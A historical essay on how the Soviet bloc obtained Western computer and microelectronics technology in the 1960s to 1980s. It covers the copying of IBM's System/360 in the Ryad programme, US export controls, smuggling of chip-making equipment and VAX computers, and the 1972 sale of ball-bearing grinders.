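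In 1966 the Ministry of the Radio Industry ordered a pilot project for a new computer family called Ryad, Russian for "row". On 27 January 1967 a joint commission of the Academy of Sciences and the GKNT recommended that Ryad adopt System/360's architecture, meaning the instructions, data formats and connections that programs rely on. V. V. Przhijalkovskiy, the programme's chief designer from 1977 to 1990, writes in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family* that the commission wanted Ryad to run existing software for IBM's machines, which it presumed the Soviet Union could get. The Central Committee and the Council of Ministers approved the programme on 30 December 1967. Buying foreign licences had also recently become possible, and the historian Anne Fitzpatrick, whom Cappiello cites, calls this the "Make-or-Take" decision.

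In *How IBM Won*, Bodrova and Kalinov (2025) used declassified Soviet archives and found that the leadership had accepted by 1967 that its earlier efforts to speed up computer development had failed. The gap with the advanced countries was still growing. They also blame ministries that looked after their own interests, and leaders who did not grasp how important the computer industry was and ignored alternatives that leading scientists proposed.

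Other sources date the decision differently. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, recalled that a senior Academy official had leaked it almost exactly ten years earlier, whereas the official history gave December 1969. The first date seems too early for a formal decision because IBM had only just announced System/360, though Soviet engineers may well have been interested at once. In December 1969, the minister ended a late attempt to change course.

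Bashir Rameev, who had designed the Ural computers and was now a deputy chief designer of Ryad, led that attempt. He proposed following the British firm ICL and the German firm Siemens, whose computers derived from a design by the American company RCA. The Soviet Union already had some of these machines, and the Europeans were ready to help. His opponents replied that the Ryad team had already done a lot of work on the IBM design. They also thought IBM's software was better and that they could obtain it despite the embargo. When the minister sided with them, Rameev left the project, as did Mikhail Sulim, the deputy minister who had supported him.

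V. K. Levin, who led the pilot project, gave a more practical reason for the outcome in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*. IBM had to supply manuals to customers worldwide, so its documentation was fairly complete. Many ordinary Soviet bookshops sold translations of it. The European firms' documentation was worse. Their licences cost less than IBM's, but the Soviet government did not provide the foreign currency in time.

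The Soviet planners passed over suppliers who were willing to help and chose IBM, which the American embargo largely kept out of their market. They wanted IBM's design because it was the most widely used in the world and had the most software, not because it was embargoed. They could also learn a good deal about it from books sold to the public.

### What the Ryad designers copied

Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland joined the project in 1969. Factories in the bloc eventually made several thousand Ryad computers, which ran much as IBM's did. The designers kept IBM's architecture and instruction set, and the interfaces through which the processor exchanged data with other equipment, but did not copy the electrical and mechanical components in detail. Goodman called this "functional duplication". A year earlier, in *The Soviet Bloc's Unified System of Computers* (1978),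 he and N. C. Davis had described Ryad more loosely as "effectively a reverse engineering" of System/360.

The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) compared Ryad computers with IBM's and found no Ryad model that exactly matched an IBM model in arithmetic speed and storage. Ryad used integrated circuits, while the corresponding IBM computers used an older hybrid type. IBM's microcode, the lowest layer of software, was closely tied to the circuits it controlled, so it was practically useless for Ryad. Soviet engineers may have tried to use it anyway in the first model, the ES-1020, which could explain some of that machine's early failures.

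Compatibility varied by model. The East German ES-1040 ran an unmodified IBM operating system without trouble, but Hungarian users failed to run a System/360 program on an ES-1020. The Soviet versions of the operating systems kept IBM's commands and messages in English, and some operators had to work with a dictionary.

### How they obtained the material

The Soviet Union and its allies used almost every method they had to collect information on IBM's computers. The CIA concluded that technical information, both open and proprietary, helped the Ryad designers more than actual IBM machines did.

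Much of this information was easy to get. Several bloc countries legally bought small and medium-sized System/360 computers, which came with software and the right to join SHARE, the main association of IBM users. Their computer scientists met Western colleagues at conferences, exchanged visits and hired Western consultants. Goodman thought that the United States could not effectively withhold the software, because thousands of IBM customers had it, and that a serious attempt to do so would have harmed Americans more than the Soviet Union.

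Soviet collectors also used covert means. In 1967 two of Levin's colleagues worked out which System/360 documents were missing. Levin wrote that these "were to be obtained" but did not say how. Later, smugglers delivered whole machines. In 1975 the American trade magazine *Datamation* described how Peter Lorenz had shipped IBM hardware to the Soviet Union. Goodman acknowledged that covert procurement had helped but did not think the information was especially hard to find, and pointed out that Soviet spies regularly obtained much better protected American defence secrets.

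It is unclear how much of the material came from Line X. Spies probably filled gaps in knowledge that was mostly open or commercially available, which would make Ryad a poor example of an industry built on stolen secrets.

### What the choice cost

Soviet planners hoped following IBM would save time and money. In the early 1970s the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* estimated that the programme was already at least three years behind schedule. The software was especially disappointing. Western experts judged that the bloc took about as long to duplicate IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them. The Soviet programmers had to work around many small differences in hardware, and the young ones found it tedious to adapt somebody else's code. They also had little experience of integrating and testing large systems, which is hard to learn from manuals.

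The Soviet Union caused some of these problems itself. At the first meeting of the chief designers, in January 1969, it secured final control over the project for the Defence Ministry's inspectors. Przhijalkovskiy thought this made the equipment more reliable but also heavier, slower to develop and notably more expensive. The Defence Ministry then bought no more than a fifth of the computers, so civilian customers paid for military standards they mostly did not need.

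Copying IBM also kept the bloc behind it, because Ryad's designers had to wait for each new IBM product and then reproduce it to remain compatible. The CIA estimated that the designers were about seven years behind the West in the mid-1970s. It expected that in the late 1980s they would be using computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, a lag of about 15 years.

It is harder to say what Soviet designers would have achieved on their own. Bodrova and Kalinov plainly think the government gave up too early on its own scientists. Levin, who had his own decision to defend, maintained that nobody in the country would have made a serious attempt at original system software. His view has some independent support. In September 1969 the academician A. A. Dorodnitsyn, who had chaired the 1967 commission, told officials that the Soviet Union had about as much software as the United States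 had in 1960.

The alternative that Rameev proposed in 1969 was hardly more independent. RCA had been the first company after IBM to build computers on System/360's architecture, so Soviet engineers would still have been copying a design derived from IBM's. Japanese companies also copied the architecture, with more success than anyone else. A good part of the Soviet computer industry stayed outside Ryad and went on building military and scientific computers in secret. The programme probably displaced some original Soviet work in general-purpose computing, but it also gave ordinary users their first disk storage and dependable printers.

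### Nixon's directive of March 1974

Détente had created new opportunities for trade with communist countries. In late 1973, while the first Ryad models were going into production, President Nixon asked his Council on International Economic Policy which computers, and which technology for making them, the United States could prudently export to those countries. Weiss ran the study, which weighed the economic gain from sales against the risk to national security.

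His group concluded that the Soviet Union was short of computers and of the money to import many. It assumed that Soviet buyers would spend their limited foreign currency on the most powerful machines. Those were the most dangerous to sell, because governments used them for nuclear weapons calculations and cryptography. The likely profits were therefore small and the risk was large. The group recommended allowing exports of somewhat more powerful computers, restricting the technology for making them, and banning exports of the largest.

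On 14 March 1974, Nixon approved the computer export policy set out in the White House's *National Security Decision Memorandum 247* (1974). The policy measured a computer's power by its "processing data rate" and raised the limit for an easier export procedure from 8 million to 32 million bits per second. Officials would review more powerful computers case by case and approve their export only for "demonstrably peaceful applications".

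He also lifted controls on electromechanical peripherals, broadly equipment such as card readers and printers, and on their spare parts. He kept the restrictions on the technology, production facilities and specialised programs used to design and produce computers, storage devices, fast memories and electronic components. China, which had faced stricter rules, would now get the same treatment as the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe.

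The memorandum does not contain the outright ban on the largest computers that Weiss remembered. Nixon may have set one in the attached table of permitted sales, which the State Department's historians did not publish. Alternatively, case-by-case review may have amounted to a ban in practice. The historians could not find the study.

### Whether the directive sent Line X after IBM

Weiss argued that NSDM 247 "eliminated the West as an open source" of powerful computers. He wrote that Soviet engineers would now have to design and build their own, and that Line X would have to obtain through espionage whatever they could not develop.

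The order only partly fits this. Nixon allowed computers four times as powerful as before to be sold under the easier procedure. The restrictions on technology were to "continue", so Soviet engineers lost no existing access to it. The directive confirmed that they could not count on détente to give them the most powerful computers or the means of making them.

The dates also count against the broader claim, because NSDM 247 was issued in March 1974, too late to have caused the copying or started the collecting. The commission had recommended IBM's architecture seven years earlier, and the minister had confirmed the choice more than four years earlier. The ES-1020 passed its tests in 1971, and the bloc displayed six models in Moscow in May 1973. Levin's colleagues had drawn up their account of missing documents in 1967, and Line X officers were visiting American computer firms with Soviet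 delegations from 1972.

The VPK's request for documents on the IBM 370, the successor to System/360, does fit Weiss's order of events. The Ministry of the Radio Industry almost certainly made the request in 1974 or later, because it ruled out operating-system data from before 1974. The ministry also wanted news of IBM's latest projects. The VPK gave the job to the KGB.

But the ministry had good reason to make this request whatever Nixon decided. The bloc was designing a second generation of Ryad computers to match the 370, and completed the first prototypes in 1976. Its engineers had based their designs on IBM's, so they needed to know what IBM was doing next. The cut-off date also suggests that the ministry already had older material on the 370, introduced around 1970, and wanted to update it. A VPK list from 1972 or 1973 would show whether the KGB had the same assignment before the directive,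 but the Vetrov papers published by the American government do not go back that far.

A more modest version of Weiss's claim is plausible, namely that the directive, or the older restrictions it continued, may have determined how the Soviet Union obtained particular items. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the KGB acquired computer disk memories that Soviet industry used in developing disk drives for military Ryad computers. Nixon had kept export controls on the technology for such storage devices while freeing simpler peripherals. This is consistent with restrictions pushing some work towards the KGB, though one example cannot show that the Soviet Union would otherwise have bought the drives.

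IBM's own secrecy could have the same effect. Soviet officials failed to get a blanket licence for the software that gave the 370 its virtual memory, a way of using disk storage as if it were main memory. IBM was also moving more of its operating system into proprietary microcode, which customers could not read. The CIA predicted in 1980 that the bloc would respond by aiming clandestine collection at IBM. This was only a forecast, but it fits the VPK's practice of turning to spies when open sources no longer supplied what it needed.

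### Supercomputers

The United States guarded supercomputers, the fastest machines of their day, more closely than any other class of computer, and it was careful even with allies. When the American company Control Data was negotiating to sell an advanced computer to France, the question went to President Ford. *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford* reminded the president that in 1974 the government had advised IBM against discussing a computer for French nuclear weapons work.

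Soviet scientists wanted supercomputers. Levin recalled that those who worked on high-performance computers admired Control Data's 6600 of 1963–64. Their own best machine was the BESM-6, and Soviet factories built more than 150 of them between 1965 and 1977. Until 1973 its processor was at least ten times as powerful as that of any other computer in Soviet serial production, but it was much less powerful than the 6600. Slow memory and unreliable peripherals further limited its performance.

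The Soviet Union then tried to buy a Cyber 76, a later and faster Control Data machine. *Time* reported in *Soviet Union: Computer Games* that President Carter at first favoured the sale but had second thoughts, and the Commerce Department refused the export licence. *Time* approved of the refusal, partly because Moscow was unlikely to become a big customer, as it lacked hard currency and had put about $10 billion into its own computer industry between 1970 and 1975. Bohdan Szuprowicz, a consultant on Soviet computers, saw signs that Moscow was acquiring only a sample of the most advanced Western machines it was allowed to have.

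The most ambitious domestic Soviet project was Elbrus, a line of large scientific computers. Western specialists knew of two models by 1979. Goodman thought that Elbrus-1 resembled the B7700, a large computer from the American firm Burroughs, but he could not tell how much the Soviet designers had copied because so much of their industry was secret.

Roald Sagdeev, who had been Mikhail Gorbachev's science adviser, evidently did not consider Elbrus a supercomputer. Weiss reports that Sagdeev, writing in 1994, put the Soviet lag in computers and microelectronics at 15 years and called the lack of a domestic supercomputer the most striking sign of it. The leadership regarded such a machine as a "strategic attribute" that a superpower had no excuse for lacking. Sagdeev's estimate is a round number from memory, but it agrees well with the CIA's 1980 forecast for general-purpose computers.

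Weiss adds that Line X never acquired designs for a supercomputer. He was well placed to know what Vetrov's papers contained, but they end in early 1982 and mainly describe the work of one service. The GRU, which outdid the KGB in this field, could have obtained a supercomputer design without Weiss hearing about it. If it did, the design was of little use, because Soviet industry still had no supercomputer, according to Sagdeev.

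The Soviets badly wanted supercomputers and the West strictly denied them, but this did not lead to a successful theft, or at least not to a useful one. One likely reason is that there were far fewer supercomputers to steal than IBM mainframes. IBM had sold System/360 to tens of thousands of customers, any of whom might resell a machine or lend a manual. American engineers built only one Illiac IV, an experimental machine that Levin and his colleagues followed with fascination.

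Supercomputers were also easy to track because there were so few of them. A dummy company could order a VAX, a mid-sized computer that many ordinary firms bought, without attracting much attention. If it had ordered a supercomputer, it would have had to explain what the machine was for, and the manufacturer would normally have expected to install and service it. Soviet users would have had to keep a smuggled supercomputer running without the manufacturer's engineers or a supply of spare parts. Repairs that took hours or days in the United States could take a year in the Soviet Union, though military users got much better service than most.

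Soviet manufacturers would have had trouble building a stolen design. An example is the ES-1050, the most powerful of the first Ryad computers to reach production. Its designers used emitter-coupled logic, a very fast type of circuit, on boards with 12 layers of wiring. American engineers seldom used more than four layers for a comparable number of components, because every extra layer meant more defective boards. The Soviet designers had probably read the many Western articles praising multilayer boards, but missed that the people who had to make them later lost enthusiasm. The circuits ran extremely hot. The finished computer was much slower than any American machine with the same type of circuit, and for long periods some customers' machines barely worked.

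The nearest IBM equivalent to the ES-1050 was the System/360 Model 65, a large commercial computer far short of a supercomputer. Soviet industry had good documentation for System/360 but still could not build a reliable machine of that size. Blueprints for a much faster machine are unlikely to have helped it more. Copying was also becoming harder. The Office of the Secretary of Defense expected Soviet engineers to struggle with newer, more complex American and Japanese chips, because they would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, understand how they fitted together and then master the manufacturing process.

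Export controls probably kept finished supercomputers out of Soviet hands, since Moscow tried to buy one and Washington refused. They explain much less of the Soviet failure to build one. If Carter had approved the sale of the Cyber 76, a Soviet institute would have had a very fast computer, but Soviet factories would probably still have been unable to make another.

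## Chip-making equipment and silicon: purchase, then diversion

Soviet computer designers depended on a domestic chip industry that lacked both materials and machines. One of those materials, electronics-grade silicon, is the closest thing in the record to a before-and-after test of export controls, because Western governments left it uncontrolled for years and then restricted it. Soviet buyers bought it openly until the restrictions, then turned to smugglers.

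### Silicon before and after the restriction

Chip makers melt very pure silicon, draw it out as a single large crystal and slice the crystal into thin discs called wafers, on which they build the circuits. Soviet demand for silicon grew as the industry moved away from germanium, the material used in early transistors. By about 1973, Soviet and East European plants were shifting rapidly to silicon, according to the CIA's *Progress in the Production of Semiconductors in the USSR and Eastern Europe*.

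The Office of the Secretary of Defense reported that the Soviet Union kept acquiring silicon after the West restricted sales, by turning to diversions arranged around the world. Soviet factories had wanted silicon well before any ban, so the ban changed how they got it but did not create the demand.

It is less clear when the rule changed. The Office of the Secretary of Defense placed the open purchases before 1980, which suggests that the United States imposed a control in about that year. But *Cocom Feuds Over Trade to East Bloc*, a press report from July 1984, listed silicon among the goods that COCOM had added to its controls since early that spring. The United States probably acted first, and its allies followed about four years later. If so, West German and Japanese suppliers may have been free to keep selling to the Soviet Union in the meantime, unless their own governments stopped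 them, and Soviet buyers would have needed diverters only for American silicon. It is also possible that 1980 was only a rough date and that nobody restricted silicon until 1984, little more than a year before the Pentagon's account of the diversions.

In March 1960, COCOM members discussed a West German proposal to sell Poland silicon for rectifiers, which turn alternating current into direct current (COCOM, *Record of Discussion on Proposed German Export to Poland of Silicon*, 1960). The committee may therefore have controlled some silicon in 1960 and lifted those controls later.

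The Office of the Secretary of Defense did not explain why governments restricted silicon when they did. The obvious reason is that integrated circuits had become essential to weapons, and a country that imports hundreds of tons of silicon probably cannot make enough at home. Politics within the alliance also affected the timing. Richard Perle, who led the Pentagon's campaign for tighter controls, had been fighting the Commerce and State Departments, and the allies stalled until they knew what Washington wanted. By mid-1984 the Pentagon had softened its approach. "We have mellowed some, but they have hardened some, too," said Stephen Bryen, who ran its export-control staff.

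Silicon would be a much better test of the restriction if the quantities were known. The Office of the Secretary of Defense gave no tonnage for the diverted silicon and no price for either period. If smugglers delivered as much as lawful suppliers had, the restriction did little except raise Soviet costs. If they delivered a tenth as much, it may have hurt Soviet chip production badly, even though it also led to smuggling. The only hint about price is a general remark that Soviet customers paid diverters well but not outrageously.

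The silicon trade went to smugglers rather than spies because a chip factory needed silicon by the ton.

### The embargo after Afghanistan

The wider tightening after the invasion of Afghanistan began in January 1980, when President Carter suspended all validated licences for exports to the Soviet Union. American firms had to apply for these licences individually to sell sensitive goods. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Transfer of United States High Technology to the Soviet Union* (1982) lists a Commerce Department announcement of 11 January that denied more than $1 billion in licences. The Heritage Foundation's *Strategic Trade with Moscow* noted that the government had suspended the licences rather than revoked them, though it later revoked some.

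The suspension alone could not have stopped silicon sales. If silicon was uncontrolled, exporters had no licence for the president to suspend, and officials had to put it on a control list before they could restrict sales.

American policy changed abruptly after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In mid-1978 an American company had received three licences to give the Soviet Union technical data on making and applying protective coatings for metal. The Defense Department objected at first, because manufacturers used the same methods on military jet engines, but gave way at a time when officials were trying not to be too restrictive. After the invasion it demanded that the licences be withdrawn. According to *Details of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983), a report by the GAO, which audits for the US Congress, the government revoked the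 licences on essentially the same information it had used to approve them 21 months earlier. When the licences were suspended, the company had already handed over all the technical data, but most of the related equipment had not yet been shipped.

The shock that led to the 1980 controls had nothing to do with what Soviet factories needed, so a change in Soviet behaviour soon afterwards was probably a response to the controls. This inference is weaker for the controls COCOM added in 1984, because by then Western officials had read Vetrov's papers and could choose controls to match known Soviet requests.

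The United States also wanted its allies to be stricter. In March 1980 it proposed that COCOM adopt a "no-exceptions" policy, under which members would stop granting case-by-case approval for sales of embargoed goods. The proposal still allowed some exceptions, including one for items that protected the West's access to vital supplies. *Papers for SIG-IEP Circulation*, a set of US government documents, records the American example of a computer to regulate the flow of gas through the Orenburg pipeline.

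After the embargo the Soviet Union relied more on the East European intelligence services, although no published figures show how much more. Moscow had already used these services before 1980. They had set up dummy firms in Western Europe to buy computers and microelectronics, and they approached American companies through the companies' European affiliates. Carter's suspension applied to shipments to the Soviet Union, so a buyer in Warsaw or Budapest may also have attracted less suspicion than one in Moscow.

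### Machines for whole production lines

Throughout the 1970s, much of the equipment for making chips, unlike silicon, was under embargo, and Soviet buyers diverted it. The CIA's *USSR Seeks to Build Advanced Semiconductor Industry* (1976) already described a Soviet attempt to build such an industry with embargoed Western machinery.

In one year in the early 1970s, diverters supplied the Soviet Union with 30 crystal pullers, 99 diffusion furnaces, ten mask aligners and three machines for testing integrated circuits. Diffusion furnaces heat wafers so that small amounts of other elements sink into the silicon and give it the right electrical properties. Masks are the stencils that carry a circuit's pattern. The next year, diverters supplied another 24 crystal pullers, 64 diffusion furnaces and some mask-making equipment.

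Crystal pullers draw large crystals out of melted silicon, so Soviet factories were feeding silicon they could buy legally into machines they had to smuggle. They needed both for the same purpose and probably wanted both equally. This comparison within a single industry supports the evidence from the silicon ban, and it does not depend on the ban's exact start date.

By 1982 the Soviet bloc had obtained Western equipment for every stage of chip production. This is the CIA's breakdown, which the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982) reprinted:

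| Stage | What the factory does | Western equipment obtained, legally and illegally |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing wafers | Grows silicon crystals, then slices and polishes them | Hundreds of pieces, including crystal pullers, slicers and polishers |
| Making masks | Draws the circuit patterns | Pattern generators, photorepeaters, electron-beam equipment and design software |
| Fabrication | Transfers the patterns to the wafers and forms the circuits | Many hundreds of pieces, including mask aligners, diffusion furnaces and ion implanters |
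| Assembly and testing | Cuts the wafers into chips, wires them up and checks them | Hundreds of pieces, including scribers, bonders and probe testers |

In a white paper, the Office of the Secretary of Defense later counted more than 2,500 major pieces of equipment from the early 1970s to the early 1980s. The count included uncontrolled equipment, so it does not show how many machines were smuggled. According to the same paper, smuggling, false licences and similar methods brought in at least several thousand pieces over ten years. The two figures are hard to reconcile, and the lower one is safer because it comes with a breakdown by type of machine.

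The CIA thought that this equipment and know-how, if combined, could meet all of the Soviet military's needs for high-quality microelectronics, or half of the country's total needs. But machines from different manufacturers, obtained at different times by different factories, do not automatically make a working production line. Soviet and East European buyers also went on importing finished chips, perhaps as many as 100 million a year, mostly through companies that bought them in the United States and Japan. Soviet plants were evidently not making enough good chips of their own.

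### A licensed chip plant in Poland

In March 1972 President Nixon dropped American objections to other COCOM countries selling Poland the technology for mass-producing integrated circuits. The Defense and Commerce Departments had opposed the decision, which led to the first export of this technology to the Soviet bloc. Poland was supposed to use the chips in television sets, desk calculators and small computers, but they would also work in military equipment.

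American officials suspected from the start that the foreign firm bidding for the contract would include American machines it had no permission to re-export. The firm did not make such equipment, and its country imported much of what it used from the United States. The firm's documents gave the number and type of machines but not the brand names, which the country's COCOM delegate had always refused to supply. Shortly after Nixon's approval, visitors from an American semiconductor company saw machines in Polish factories that looked identical to American ones except for their labels.

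A US team toured the factories some months later, but its hosts kept it away from much of the equipment. According to the GAO, a senior Polish official explained that Poland had acquired some of its machines illegally.

The lawful sale therefore did not end illegal acquisition in Poland, and may have provided cover for some of it. But Nixon had approved only one limited transaction, and the United States still controlled the re-export of American machines. The case is weak evidence of what Polish or Soviet buyers would have done if the West had removed the controls altogether.

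### How the trade diversion programme worked

The VPK usually wanted one example of a machine, but a manager equipping a new chip factory might need dozens of furnaces. By 1985 the Soviet Union had almost finished building its planned military microelectronics factories, and diverters had supplied much of their machinery. Soviet buyers often looked for complete production lines or entire plants, and some single operations may have delivered everything needed to design and make a chip.

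The Ministry of Foreign Trade ran the programme through its Main Engineering and Technical Administration, or GITU. GITU's staff grew from about 12 in 1970 to about 70 in 1983, and a department under it employed more than 100 others. Intelligence officers largely managed GITU, in separate KGB and GRU groups. The GRU probably held most of the intelligence posts and seems to have taken part in more diversions than the KGB.

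American officials identified more than 300 firms in over 30 countries that had taken part in diversions. They thought there were probably many more, including some that closed after a few operations, before anyone noticed them. Soviet trade officers also drew in small companies that had come to depend on lawful Soviet orders over several years and found it hard to refuse illegal requests. Nearly half of the diversions that Western authorities detected involved computers or microelectronics. In direct monetary value, the programme's illegal purchases probably far exceeded everything that collectors obtained for the VPK.

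Customs officers had little chance of catching an experienced diverter once the goods had left the original shipper. Officers needed technical training to recognise a false label on a specialised machine. Diverters could also send goods through bonded zones, where cargo in transit does not formally enter the country, and officers were reluctant to open shipments there without strong evidence of a crime. The National Academies panel thought that businessmen were better placed to notice something wrong, such as a new company whose orders did not fit the market, but found that government agencies had generally failed to ask them.

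### Richard Mueller and the VAX computers

Richard Mueller had been supplying the Soviet bloc since the early 1970s. By 1978 he dealt almost entirely with Soviet trade officials, some of whom were intelligence officers under cover. The US government put him on its list of forbidden customers in 1981. According to TIME, he nevertheless used a company he controlled, Deutsche Integrated Time, to buy two new VAX 11-780 computers from the West German subsidiary of their manufacturer, Digital Equipment. Both machines disappeared. American officials assumed they had gone to the Soviet Union but could not prove it.

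Soviet chip makers could use the VAX to design circuits. The seven that Mueller tried to send in late 1983, apparently in addition to the two that had disappeared, travelled from the United States through South Africa and then towards Sweden. American officials learned that a Swedish container ship, the *Elgaren*, was carrying contraband and alerted their West German colleagues the day before it reached Hamburg, where it would stay for only seven hours. A Hamburg judge thought the evidence insufficient and refused a search warrant. With the ship due to leave, three appeal judges overturned the decision, according to TIME's *Last-Minute Bust in Hamburg*, and the authorities seized the cargo.

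Swedish officials stopped what was apparently another part of the shipment in the port of Helsingborg, an hour before it was to leave for the Soviet Union. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1983) described it as a complete American missile-guidance system. That was probably an exaggeration, because a VAX was a general-purpose computer. Some of Mueller's equipment did reach the Soviet Union, according to the National Academies.

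The computers from Hamburg ended up with the Pentagon, which traded them to the US Air Force for an old IBM machine that it used to track export licences. Tech Monitor reported that a notice in the computer centre dedicated it to the KGB, "which funded this project".

Werner Bruchhausen, an electronics engineer, ran a similar worldwide diversion business from a mansion outside Munich. American prosecutors indicted him and three associates in Los Angeles in 1981, but British police did not arrest him until May 1985. At his trial, the prosecutor accused him of selling the Soviet Union more than $6 million worth of technology and military equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *West German ‘Techno Bandit’ Did ‘Tremendous Harm,’ Prosecutor Says*.

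Blacklisting Mueller by name did little good because Digital Equipment's salesmen saw only his company's name. The authorities stopped most of the 1983 shipment because American officials learned where it was, and they still came within hours of losing it.

### Copying Western chips

Soviet engineers also tried to make Western chips themselves, and they could easily get originals to copy. Their KR580IK80A was a modified copy of Intel's 8080A, an eight-bit microprocessor that American manufacturers put in many military systems, and it kept the American part number. They also directly copied Texas Instruments' 5400/7400 family of chips, and Soviet weapons had contained these copies since the mid-1970s.

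To copy a chip, engineers typically remove its casing, photograph the layers underneath and redraw the circuit from the photographs. They must then work out how to manufacture it, which they can learn only partly from the finished chip. Both tasks became harder as manufacturers fitted more components onto each chip. The Office of the Secretary of Defense expected each new copy to take Soviet engineers much longer and to require more advanced Western equipment.

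The National Academies panel went further and considered copying generally unproductive for dense chips. American companies needed great care and considerable time to reproduce a product in a new factory abroad, even though they had all the equipment and knew every step of the process. Soviet engineers with only a sample chip were in a far worse position. East German engineers faced similar difficulties later in the 1980s with their one-megabit memory chip.

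The panel concluded that the loss of a few units of most products would have little military significance. It made an exception for "keystone" equipment, such as a machine that could mass-produce something else. By this standard, a diffusion furnace was a more serious loss than a microprocessor, and a VAX that engineers used to design chips may have been too. As copying became harder, the machines that made and tested chips became more important for Soviet industry to obtain and for Western governments to restrict.

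### How far behind the Soviet Union remained

In the 1950s the Soviet Union was at least two to four years behind the United States in producing semiconductors, according to the CIA's *Production of Semiconductor Devices in the USSR*. The lag apparently grew over the next two decades. The CIA's *USSR*, a study of electronic instruments, judged that Soviet instruments were about ten years behind in the mid-1970s, mainly because the country lacked modern semiconductors.

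The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that the West's lead in microelectronics shrank from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to 4 to 6 years in 1985. It attributed most of the Soviet progress to Western equipment. Two years later, the National Academies panel put the Soviet Union 5 to 10 years behind and saw no sign that it was catching up.

These estimates conflict less than they seem to. The National Academies panel gave an average for most types of dual-use technology, not a figure for chips, and the ranges overlap. The panel was also describing the trend in the mid-1980s, so the gap in microelectronics could have narrowed during the previous decade and then stopped narrowing.

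To reduce its lag by four to eight years in a decade, as the Pentagon described, Soviet industry would have had to make 14 to 18 years' worth of Western progress in ten. Factories might have managed this once by replacing very old equipment with smuggled machines, but they could not have sustained that pace without a supply of each new generation of machines and the skill to run them. The Pentagon also had a reason to emphasise Soviet gains, because it wanted tighter controls.

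Roald Sagdeev's later estimate of a 15-year lag covered computers as well as microelectronics, but it is still hard to reconcile with a gap in chips of only four to six years. The gap plausibly narrowed in the late 1970s, since Soviet factories did produce working copies of Western chips, but the narrowing probably did not last. The Pentagon itself expected the gap to widen as copying became harder, and the National Academies panel thought reliance on generally outdated Western technology may have helped keep the Soviet Union behind.

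## Precision machine tools: one sale allowed, one barred

Soviet industry also wanted Western machines to make parts for missiles and submarines, and two of these purchases became scandals in the United States. In 1972 the Nixon administration let the Soviet Union buy grinding machines for miniature ball bearings, after the United States had refused to sell it such machines since 1961. In 1981 a Japanese company and a Norwegian one agreed to supply milling machines for ships' propellers despite a COCOM ban on selling the machines, and misled their own governments to get export licences.

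### Keystone equipment and the Bucy report

The grinders and the milling machines were both "keystone equipment", or machines for making other products. The term comes from a 1976 report to the US Defense Department by a panel under J. Fred Bucy, the president of Texas Instruments. The panel advised the government to control know-how and production machinery before finished products. According to *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel 1989), the panel's priorities were detailed design and manufacturing instructions, keystone equipment for manufacturing and testing, and products that came with extensive information on how to use them.

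The panel also considered "active" transfers, such as training a customer's staff or building a whole factory, more dangerous than "passive" ones, such as trade fairs. It expected controls to slow the spread of technology enough to protect the American lead, but not to keep it out of Soviet hands for ever.

Congress wrote this approach into the Export Administration Act of 1979, but it was hard to apply. The Defense Department's first list of critical technologies, in October 1980, included dozens of broad fields such as videodisk recording and polymers. Gustafson (1981), in the RAND study *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, thought the entire Commerce Department would have been too small to administer controls on them all. He also objected that the list took no account of whether Soviet industry could absorb a technology and build on it. His main example was the ball-bearing grinders.

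### Eleven years without American grinders

Miniature ball bearings have many civilian uses, including in commercial aircraft, but they were also essential to the gyroscopes that guided American and Soviet long-range missiles. The Bryant company of Vermont made machines that ground the grooves in which the balls run. In 1961 the Commerce Department revoked licences to export such machines to the Soviet Union. That February, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee published a report on the proposed sale, *Proposed shipment of ball bearing machines to U.S.S.R* (1961).

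The United States later tried and failed to get COCOM to control this kind of equipment, so its refusal did not bind other countries. Soviet buyers acquired similar machines from other countries before 1972. A Swiss manufacturer had reportedly sold them grinders and finished bearings.

Soviet industry said it spent 215 million "exchange rubles" on machine tools for instrument bearings in 1971–75. A Leningrad newspaper gave Bryant's price as $75,000 a machine. At that price, the 168 machines that Washington eventually approved would have cost $12.6 million. The official exchange rate valued the ruble at more than a dollar, so this was less than 6 percent of the reported spending. If these figures are even roughly right, most of the money went to other suppliers, even though the American ban ended early in the period.

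The Soviet Union had also tried to make its own grinders. In the late 1950s the Il'ich factory in Leningrad failed to build machines accurate to less than a thousandth of a millimetre. For years afterwards Soviet plants relied on skilled workers who finished bearings largely by hand, and inspectors rejected much of the output. Around the end of the 1960s Bryant's president toured the Il'ich factory. According to the Leningrad newspaper, he told his hosts that even drawings of all his machines would do them no good, because they lacked the equipment, materials and staff to build them.

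Neither Gustafson nor the GAO mentions any Soviet attempt to steal or smuggle Bryant's machines during the ban. An attempt could have gone unnoticed, but the Soviets had little reason to make one because comparable machines were on sale elsewhere.

### How Washington changed its mind

In spring 1972 the committee of American agencies that reviewed export licences considered the grinders again and unanimously recommended refusal, despite evidence that several foreign manufacturers offered comparable machines. The White House received the recommendation just before President Nixon left for Moscow and never adopted it.

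After Nixon returned, officials reopened the case, arguing that the Soviet Union could buy such machines elsewhere. The GAO pointed out that this contradicted Nixon's trade policy, which ruled out that argument when an export would contribute significantly to Soviet weapons. A Commerce Department technician visited a Swiss bearing factory, watched American and Swiss grinders running side by side, and concluded that they were comparable. The Defense Department then dropped its objection without ever considering whether the Swiss might be persuaded to stop selling. The committee reversed its unanimous refusal after four months, without much discussion.

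The Commerce Department approved the sale of 168 machines in August 1972. Schlafly, a fierce critic of the sale, says in *Exporting U.S. Technology* that the Soviet Union imported 164. The GAO found that all the officials who reviewed the sale knew the machines would probably ease a Soviet military shortage of precision bearings.

### Soviet engineers build their own

In 1971, before the American sale, the Soviet leadership decided to try again to develop its own grinders. The Leningrad newspaper mentioned the worry that Bryant might refuse to trade for political reasons. Gustafson thought growing demand for bearings and the cost of imports mattered more to the decision than any particular event in the West, since relations with the United States were improving at the time.

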